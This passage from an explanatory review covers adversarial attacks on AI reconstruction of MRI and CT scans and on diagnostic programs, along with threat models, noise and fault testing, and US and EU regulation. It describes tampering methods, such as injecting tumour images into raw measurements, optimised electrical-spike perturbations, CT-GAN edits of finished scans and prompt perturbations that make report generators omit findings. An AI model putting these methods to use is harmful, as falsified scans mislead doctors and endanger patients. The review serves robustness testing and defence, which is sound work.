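Other programs can also use the finished image. In *No Evidence of Disease*, Irshad, Kim and Kim (2026) attacked two models that generate radiology reports from chest CT scans. By perturbing both the scan and the text prompt, they made the models omit high-risk findings, such as nodules, or report false ones. A doctor who reads only the report has no image to compare it with. But the attack starts from the finished scan, so it doesn't show whether a perturbation of the sinogram would survive reconstruction and have the same effect. It also alters the prompt, which no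 scanner error would do.

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, studied a model observer, a network that replaces a human reader when researchers assess image quality, and that helps them choose the radiation dose. It looks for faint cylinders, 3 to 7 millimetres wide, in images of a plastic test object, and gives their position and a confidence score from 0 to 3. A successful attack could make a poor scan setting look adequate, which might affect many patients.

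The fast gradient sign method changed up to 75% of the confidence scores with perturbations too small to see. A slower attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation succeeded in 52% of cases for the score and 55% for the position. Adversarial training on the score lowered the slower attack's success rate to 7%, with no significant loss of accuracy on clean images. The conflict that can blur reconstructed images doesn't arise here, because the perturbation leaves the cylinder in place and the original answer stays correct. The fast attack still succeeded in about 60% of cases at larger perturbations. The test object was also a plastic block with one insert per image, which is much simpler than a patient.

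### The radiologist's threshold

A human reader also turns a continuous image into a decision. *Estimating Task-based Performance Bounds for Accelerated MRI Image Reconstruction Methods* (Li, Kc and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model of detection, in which a reader reduces the image to one number and reports a lesion if the number exceeds a threshold.

For example, a reader could average the extra brightness over the 25 pixels of the earlier example's lesion, which was 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, and report a lesion if the average exceeds 0.15. In a healthy patient, an error of just over 0.15 in each of these pixels causes a false alarm. This error has a length of about 0.75, or 0.6% of the image's length, and the PSNR is still about 51 decibels. Random noise of the same length, spread over all 65,536 pixels, would typically change the average by only 0.0006.

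A small overall error can therefore cross the threshold if it is concentrated in the pattern the reader looks for. An even smaller error is enough if the patient is already close to the threshold. A faint lesion 0.16 brighter than its surroundings drops below 0.15 with an error of just over 0.01 per pixel, or about 0.04% of the image. The threshold can also vary, since a radiologist may accept weaker evidence in a patient with known cancer.

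In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists rated their confidence in each suspected lesion from 1 to 5, and a lesion counted as detected if at least one of them gave it 3 or more. The 44 patients each had scans at several doses. Low-dose scans with learned reconstruction had less noise than standard-dose scans with iterative reconstruction (8.8 against 11.2 Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale) and a higher contrast-to-noise ratio (6.3 against 5.6). But the radiologists detected 45.1% of the 233 lesions up to 10 millimetres wide on the low-dose scans, compared with 79.4% on the standard-dose scans.

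The lower dose caused this loss, since the two reconstruction methods performed about equally at the same dose. The contrast-to-noise ratio did not reflect the loss because it compared the liver with a back muscle, not the lesions with the surrounding liver. The comparison may slightly favour the standard dose, because the radiologist who established which lesions were real relied partly on the standard-dose scans.

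Readers also judge whether to trust an image. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an error plausible enough to pass as real, with a threshold that depends on the task and the reader. It separates impactful hallucinations, which affect the task, from benign ones. Errors that change the diagnosis are most dangerous when they look plausible, because radiologists can recognise and allow for familiar artefacts. A method that makes fewer impactful errors could therefore still be worse for patients if those errors look more plausible.

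*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) measured how often experts notice such changes. The researchers used neural networks to add cancerous-looking tissue to mammograms or remove it. A diagnostic program changed its answer in 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly, and five breast-imaging specialists recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The program's new answer was arguably correct for many of these images, since a mammogram with its tumour removed looks healthy. The researchers edited finished images, so changes caused by perturbing a scan might be easier or harder to recognise.

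### Measuring what the reader needs

Task-based measures score a reconstruction by how well a reader can perform a particular task with it. A common one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the reader scores a random image with a lesion higher than a random image without one, so it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

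Li and colleagues used simulated eight-coil brain scans to compare a U-Net with a simple method that combines the zero-filled images from the coils. At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.108 to 0.023 and raised the SSIM from 0.68 to 0.97. But it did not make small lesions easier to detect, and in the images shown, the lesion disappeared at fourfold acceleration and above.

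Li and colleagues also estimated the highest AUC that any reconstruction could allow, which is the AUC of an ideal observer that compares how probable the measurements y are with and without a lesion. No reconstruction can give a reader a higher AUC, because it is computed from the same y. This limit fell as acceleration increased. They approximated the ideal observer with a trained network, so the true limit may be somewhat higher.

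In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fine detail by having a model observer, standing in for a human reader, judge whether a bright mark was a short line or two dots. In a separate check, the model observer's results stayed within 0.1 of those of trained human readers. At 16-fold acceleration, a U-Net had a PSNR of 33.5 decibels against 26.6 for the simple method, but the observer performed similarly or slightly worse on the U-Net's images for most mark sizes. Compared with complete data, the U-Net's AUC was about 40% lower for 4-millimetre marks and 10% lower for 5-millimetre marks. In one example, the U-Net turned a line into two dots. Both studies tested U-Nets that only clean up a finished image, so unrolled networks might do better.

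Many clinical tasks require a measurement rather than a yes-or-no answer. In *Segmentation-guided MRI reconstruction for meaningfully diverse reconstructions*, Morshuis, Hein and Baumgartner (2024) steered a diffusion model towards knee images in which a segmentation network would label as much or as little of a tissue as possible, while requiring both images to fit the same scan data. At eightfold acceleration, the region in dispute was typically 32% of the larger volume, compared with 7.5% between the extremes of 16 ordinary samples. The average SSIM was 0.857 in both cases. A volume can therefore be quite uncertain even when the data are not perturbed, although part of the 32% may come from weaknesses in the segmentation network.

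PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM are useful for finding gross failures, but they can't establish that an image is good enough for a diagnosis. AUC is a closer measure of that, but if a new reconstruction makes every lesion and every false spot fainter by the same amount, the AUC stays the same while a radiologist who keeps the old threshold misses more lesions. Tests therefore also need to measure the rates of missed lesions and false alarms at the threshold radiologists use. Because these rates are averages over patients, a search for the worst perturbation is still necessary.

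### Testing the stages alone and together

A test of the reconstruction alone should check whether small features survive and whether a localised attack can add or remove them. Buğday and colleagues used a white line as the target of their attack, but suggest using real abnormalities from annotated scans, such as a torn meniscus added to the image of a healthy knee. A test of the classifier should perturb finished images and include the errors that reconstruction methods typically make, such as blurring and false texture.

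Passing both tests does not guarantee that the chain is safe. The bound g/(L₁L₂) needs upper limits on both slopes, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that finding even a moderately sized network's exact Lipschitz constant takes an extreme amount of computation. Attacks give only lower estimates of the slopes, so multiplying these estimates cannot guarantee safety. Attacking the measurements to change the final decision directly tests whether one perturbation can exploit weaknesses in both stages.

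If such an attack succeeds, the intermediate image helps locate the fault. If a radiologist would still read the image correctly, as with the digits, the classifier needs fixing. If the image shows a false lesion, the transfer test described earlier can show whether the lesion is already in the measurements. The whole chain has to be retested whenever one stage changes, because even a more accurate reconstruction may let through patterns that the old one suppressed and that the classifier is sensitive to.

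## Threat models for medical scanners

In most experiments so far, researchers could read a network's weights and change its measurements in any way within the perturbation budget. A threat model describes who or what could perturb a working scanner's measurements, and with what access, knowledge, limits and aim. These details determine which perturbations are worth testing. An intruder who wants to hide a tumour can search for the worst perturbation, whereas electrical noise would produce it only by chance.

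### Tampering with raw measurements

To attack the reconstruction, an intruder must change the measurements after the scanner records them and before the network uses them. On most commercial scanners, recording and reconstruction both happen inside the manufacturer's own system. Saberi and colleagues consider an attack unlikely in such closed pipelines, and Genzel and colleagues write that medical imaging typically has no "adversary" who deliberately manipulates the measurements.

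To run projected gradient ascent, the intruder would also need to know the network's weights, the sampling pattern and, with several coils, the sensitivity of each coil, which changes with the patient's body and position. Buğday and colleagues had all of this because they attacked published networks on public data, but manufacturers disclose few details of their products. The search also requires many reconstructions, and it would have to finish before the scanner produced the image.

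Some results lower these requirements. Han and colleagues found with a diffusion model that a perturbation designed for one network can also harm another. Gottschling and colleagues damaged AUTOMAP's reconstruction of one brain image with perturbations computed for a different image, so an attacker may be able to prepare perturbations in advance instead of computing new ones for each patient. The attacker also does not need the complete scan as a reference. Saberi and colleagues usually maximised the change in the network's own output, since a real attacker could not know the correct image. When they gave the attacker the correct image too, the quality after their correction was practically the same (32.6 decibels instead of 32.4).

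Instead of computing a worst-case perturbation, an intruder who can overwrite the measurements of an image x can more simply replace them with A(x + r), where r is a picture of a tumour. Any accurate reconstruction method, including TV minimisation, will then show the tumour, and the intruder doesn't need to know anything about the network. The change doesn't have to be small, because nobody inspects k-space. A worst-case perturbation would be more useful to someone who can only add a weak disturbance to the data, for example by transmitting radio interference from outside the scanner room. That signal would be hard to control precisely, because it would have to get through the room's shielding and match the timing of the readings.

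Attackers could reach raw data more easily if hospitals sent it to outside computers for reconstruction or ran software from several suppliers. Open-source reconstruction software could also give attackers the network's weights. These changes would weaken the argument that closed systems make attacks unlikely.

Someone with access to the training data could also attack the network by altering that data. In the earlier experiment, a single doctored training image made a U-Net produce Mickey Mouse, but only in versions of the same brain image, so we don't know whether one such image could affect other patients.

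### Finished images are easier to reach

Finished images pass from the scanner through the hospital's network to an archive and the radiologists' computers. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to add lung cancer to finished CT scans or remove it, and the altered scans misled experienced radiologists. They also intercepted and altered scans on a working hospital network in a penetration test, a simulated break-in approved by the network's owner. They list possible motives that include insurance fraud, sabotaging research and stopping a political candidate.

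A more robust reconstruction network would not prevent this attack, because the intruder changes the image after reconstruction. A digital signature that the scanner attaches to each image could reveal the change. But it would not reveal tampering with the raw data, since the scanner would then sign the false image.

Ransomware attacks are good evidence that criminals can break into healthcare networks, but not that they want to falsify images. In May 2024, an attack left Ascension, a chain of about 140 US hospitals, without its electronic health records for weeks. The following month, another attack disabled the systems of Synnovis, a pathology provider, and severely limited blood testing at several large London hospitals. In both cases, the attackers locked computers and stole data to extort money. They had no use for subtle changes to scans, which work only if nobody notices them.

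Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, describe a financial motive. If an insurer uses a program to check whether a patient's images justify a treatment, the clinic that submits the images can make money by fooling the program. The clinic already has the images, so it doesn't have to break into anything, but it has to keep the change small because a human auditor may look at the same image later.

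An attacker who targets a diagnostic classifier keeps the perturbation small so that the image still looks normal while the classifier gives a wrong answer. In an attack on a reconstruction, the attacker wants the image itself to change, and keeping the change to k-space small helps only if something checks the raw data. This difference has nothing to do with whether the output is continuous. Because the attacks differ in this way, a low risk of attacks on reconstructions is weak evidence about the risk to the programs that read the images.

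### Errors that nobody chose

Genzel and colleagues consider robustness to random perturbations more important in practice than robustness to attacks. The most familiar source of random perturbations is thermal noise, which comes from the patient's body and the receiving electronics. It varies from reading to reading, averages to zero and is well described by a Gaussian distribution. Its strength can be measured on the scanner, so testers don't have to guess how large the perturbations should be.

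Movement causes a different kind of error. If a patient shifts sideways during an MRI scan, each stripe pattern in the image keeps its strength, but its offset changes. A shift of distance d changes the reading for stripes with spacing p by

2 sin(πd/p)

times its original size, for shifts smaller than the spacing. For example, a shift of 1 millimetre changes the reading for stripes 100 millimetres apart by about 6%, but it changes the reading for stripes 4 millimetres apart by 141%. If the patient moves halfway through, the later readings no longer fit the earlier ones. Adding the same amount of Gaussian noise to every reading is a poor test for this, because movement errors depend on the image, follow a pattern and can be larger than the readings themselves.

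Hardware faults can also look like disease. Saberi and colleagues cite a 2020 report by Kashani and colleagues in which artefacts from a faulty head coil mimicked a malformation of the brain's cortex in the assessment of childhood epilepsy. A list of individually small perturbations might not include such a fault, because the fault can affect everything that one coil records.

Finally, a network can produce false details even when nothing has gone wrong with the scan. The review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* reports that the organisers of the second fastMRI challenge found hallucinations in many of the top-performing models. Some hallucinations made abnormal structures look normal, and SSIM did not reveal them. Gottschling and colleagues show a similar failure in the challenge's baseline network, which hallucinated on noiseless brain data at eightfold acceleration.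 Robustness to noise would not have prevented this, because the scan had not collected the information the network needed.

### Electrical spikes as a sparse attack

Saberi and colleagues looked for a worst-case attack that resembles a real fault. Unstable power to the gradient coils or poor shielding of the room can cause brief electrical spikes, each corrupting a single reading in k-space. Each wrong reading adds a pattern of stripes to the whole image. Several patterns together can look like woven fabric, which radiologists call a herringbone artefact. Strong spikes are visible even in a complete scan, but Saberi and colleagues suspected that weaker ones might go unnoticed there and still disrupt a network's reconstruction from undersampled data.

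They model the corrupted measurements as

y + ξ₁δ₁ + ξ₂δ₂ + … + ξ_Dδ_D

where y is the clean measurements and D is the number of spikes. Each δ is a list with a 1 at one k-space position and zeros everywhere else, and each ξ is the strength of the spike at that position. The attack is sparse because it changes only a few readings, and bounded because no spike may exceed a limit ε.

The test used 25 spikes, with ε set to 6% of the strongest reading. The spike positions were random, with more near the centre of k-space, where spikes produce the typical herringbone pattern. Ten steps of projected gradient ascent then adjusted the spikes' strengths to change the network's output as much as possible.

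Suppose a single coil records an image and its strongest reading is at the centre of k-space, which gives the average brightness. A spike at the limit, 6% of that reading, adds faint stripes with an amplitude of 6% of the average brightness. But further from the centre, the spike may be many times larger than the reading it corrupts.

The zero-filled images looked the same with and without the spikes, but MoDL's output contained clear artefacts. The correction based on cyclic measurement consistency removed the artefacts effectively and gave an average PSNR of 33.2 decibels and an SSIM of 0.94 over the test set. On unperturbed scans, this correction converges after about one step, so a hospital could apply it to every scan without knowing which ones contain spikes.

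This attack is closer to a natural event than most, but only the positions of the spikes were random. Their strengths were chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, and the strengths of real spikes would not be. We can estimate how much this matters with the square-root rule from the linear classifier. The 25 complex strengths are 50 real numbers, so for a single linear score the worst choice has about √50 ≈ 7 times the effect of a typical random choice of the same total size. For an attack on all 16,384 readings in the earlier single-coil example, the factor is √32,768 ≈ 181. Random spikes are therefore much more likely to come close to their worst case than random noise in every reading.

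The rule is only a rough guide for a nonlinear network. Running the same test with random strengths would show how often ordinary spikes cause harm. Attacking total variation (TV) minimisation with spikes would show whether networks are unusually sensitive to them.

### A nonzero probability is not a rate

Gottschling and colleagues formalized the earlier argument about a ball of harmful perturbations as a theorem. They proved that if a continuous reconstruction map recovers an image accurately but returns a very different one for nearly the same measurements, Gaussian noise has a nonzero probability of being harmful.

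That is correct, but the probability can take almost any value. In the earlier tumour example, suppose a network shows the tumour whenever the data pass the halfway point between the two patients' exact measurements. The table shows how often zero-mean Gaussian noise would then produce a false tumour in the healthy patient.

| Standard deviation of the noise in each real number | Scans with a false tumour |
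|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 370 |
| 0.0005 | 1 in 77 million |

This network jumps from one image to the other, but a steep continuous change gives nearly the same figures. The theorem applies equally to all three rows. In the first row, the network is useless. In the last, a hospital system with a million such scans a year would expect one false tumour in 77 years. Saberi and colleagues cite this work to support their statement that worst-case perturbations "are not rare events", but a nonzero probability alone doesn't justify that.

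The second part of the theorem guarantees that, for any probability below 100%, some Gaussian noise distribution causes harm at least that often. Its mean has a length of at most η, the small number that limits the difference between the two sets of measurements. We can get such a distribution by choosing the harmful perturbation itself as the mean and making the random part so small that nearly every draw is harmful. In the last row of the table, adding the constant Az to the noise reverses the result, so that all but one scan in 77 million show the false tumour.

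Thermal noise has no constant part. A persistent fault or a stray radio signal might have one, but it would also have to point in a harmful direction to damage the reconstruction. The AUTOMAP experiment used three noise vectors whose means came from a worst-case search on another image. The resulting severe artefacts show that a constant error can do harm without being tailored to the patient, though a real fault may not resemble the result of such a search.

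Gottschling and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem doesn't specify the variance of the noise. They address it in another theorem, for measurements that keep some of the coefficients of a length-preserving transform, as in single-coil MRI. Suppose the measurements of an image x′, and all measurements within a distance δ of them, lead to reconstructions far from x. Noise added to the measurements of x is then harmful if it falls within δ of the shift A(x′ − x). If the mean of the noise is within δ of that shift, the probability of harm approaches 1 as the number of readings grows and the variance shrinks.

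Zero-mean noise can never meet this condition, because the theorem also assumes that the shift is longer than δ, which puts a mean of zero too far away. For such noise, the theorem shows only that harm is at least as likely as the noise landing in the ball. If δ is half the length of the shift and there are 77 complex readings, as in the tumour example, the probability of landing in the ball is below 10⁻⁴⁷ whatever the strength of the noise.

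The true probability can be far higher, as in the table, where every perturbation past the halfway point does harm and the ball contains only a tiny part of that region. The theorems therefore don't establish whether harmful noise is common or rare.

### The worst of 100 draws

An experiment in the 2020 version of the paper gives better evidence about how often random noise causes such artefacts. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 vectors of zero-mean Gaussian noise for one heart scan and reconstructed the image with each, using Deep MRI, the network that had been very fragile under attack. By eye, they picked the reconstruction with the largest artefact, which was a false dark area. They repeated the experiment with 20 new draws, again picking the worst, and with a single new draw.

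One of the 100 noise draws must be the worst, even if all of them are harmless. On average, a further draw has a 1 in 101 chance of being at least as bad as that one. If the dark area could mislead a doctor, the experiment suggests that roughly 1% of scans like this one would have an artefact at least as serious, which would be an alarming rate in a hospital. But this estimate comes from one network and one patient, the researchers judged the artefacts by eye, and it applies only to noise of the same strength.

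Random noise barely changed the average errors of the networks that Genzel and colleagues tested on knee images. For one knee image, the standard deviation of the error over 50 draws of noise was almost too small to see in their plot. In their tests with one-dimensional signals, uniform noise and noise with only two possible values gave practically the same results as Gaussian noise.

The two findings can both be true, because a small false detail hardly affects the error for the whole image. If an unrelated error the size of the earlier lesion, about 1.2% of the image's norm, were added to the U-Net's error of 8.3%, the total would be √(8.3² + 1.2²) ≈ 8.4%. Training with noise may also explain part of the difference, as it may for the attacks.

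A more direct test would add random noise of the scanner's measured strength to many patients' data and count how often a lesion appears or disappears in the reconstruction. Each noise draw requires only one reconstruction, so it takes much less computation than an attack, but detecting rare failures requires many draws. If none of n independent draws causes a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 scans fail would therefore take about 30,000 draws without a failure. The draws should also cover many patients, because a failure rate measured on one patient is weak evidence about others.

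### Worst-case search as a stress test

A search for the worst perturbation is useful even if nobody would ever carry out the attack. Genzel and colleagues call it reassuring to know the limits of what could go wrong in principle. The search can also find a weakness that thousands of random perturbations would miss, and show whether a new version of a network is more fragile than the last.

The perturbation budget should depend on the threat. An attacker could hide a perturbation whose norm is as large as that of the scanner's total noise, which was about 1.28 in the earlier example with noise of 0.01 in each reading. But that noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.01 in any single direction, so it would have to deviate by at least 128 standard deviations to reach 1.28 in the harmful direction. Many published attacks use budgets that make sense for an attacker but are almost useless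 for assessing the risk from thermal noise.

For natural noise, it is more informative to look for the smallest perturbation that causes a defined kind of harm, such as hiding a particular lesion, and to express its length in standard deviations of the noise. If the boundary between harmless and harmful perturbations is nearly flat, this number gives an approximate rate:

- At 2.8 standard deviations, noise causes the harm in about 1 scan in 370, as in the tumour example.
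- At 5 standard deviations, the rate is about 1 in 3.5 million.

The search may miss a shorter harmful perturbation, so the real rate may be higher. A network may also have many separate weaknesses. If it had 1,000, each at 5 standard deviations, the combined rate could be as high as 1 in 3,500. Random draws are a good check on the calculation when the predicted rate is high enough to observe.

Testers also need to decide what counts as harm. Granstedt and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) point out that some false details are impossible to recognise without a reference image. In one of their examples, a network sharpened a low-resolution CT image and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like spots. These errors were evident only when compared with the image from complete data, whereas the line artefacts from a scan with a limited range of angles were obvious on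 their own.

Some researchers recommend task-based tests on scans with diagnoses that doctors later confirmed by following the patients. Testing one task may not be enough, because a change that helps with one can make another harder. A false detail that doesn't affect the original diagnosis may also cause harm later if another doctor uses the image for a different decision.

### What regulators require

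The paper by Granstedt and colleagues is a scientific proposal that manufacturers are not obliged to follow. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in effect since March 2023, sets binding US cybersecurity requirements for new devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. When manufacturers apply for authorisation, they must include a plan for dealing with newly discovered vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. They must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

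These rules mainly address access, so they are most relevant to an intruder who tampers with data. They don't specify a test for adversarial perturbations or set a limit on a reconstruction network's sensitivity. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive a model. Such guidance recommends what manufacturers should submit but isn't legally binding.

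The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the measures needed against unauthorised access. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and calls for appropriate measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

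The Act originally required medical devices to meet these requirements from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until August 2028 at the latest. Neither Article 15 nor the US law gives a perturbation budget or a maximum error, so manufacturers have to justify which threats they consider and how they test for them.

The table matches each threat with a test and with the people who can reduce the risk.

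| Threat | Perturbation set | Test | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder changes raw measurements | Any change, including complete replacement | Penetration test, plus localised attacks in case the intruder can only add a small disturbance | Scanner manufacturer and hospital IT staff |
| Intruder changes finished images | Any realistic edit | Penetration test, including whether signatures reveal the edit | Hospital IT staff and archive supplier |
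| Someone submits a perturbed image to a diagnostic program | Changes that a human auditor would not notice | Attacks on the program, with and without access to its weights | Program developer and insurer |
| Thermal noise | Zero-mean Gaussian noise at the scanner's measured strength | Many random draws, and a search for the smallest harmful perturbation | Developer of the reconstruction |
| Patient movement | Changes in the offset of stripe patterns partway through the scan | Simulated movement and repeated scans of moving volunteers | Developer, and the radiographer who can repeat the scan |
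| Electrical spikes | A few readings, each changed by up to a fixed limit | Spikes with random strengths, then with the worst strengths | Service engineer and developer |
| Faulty coil | Any error in the readings of one coil | Removing or distorting one coil's data | Service engineer and manufacturer |
| Missing information | None | Undersampling complete scans that contain confirmed lesions | Developer, and the hospital staff who choose the acceleration |
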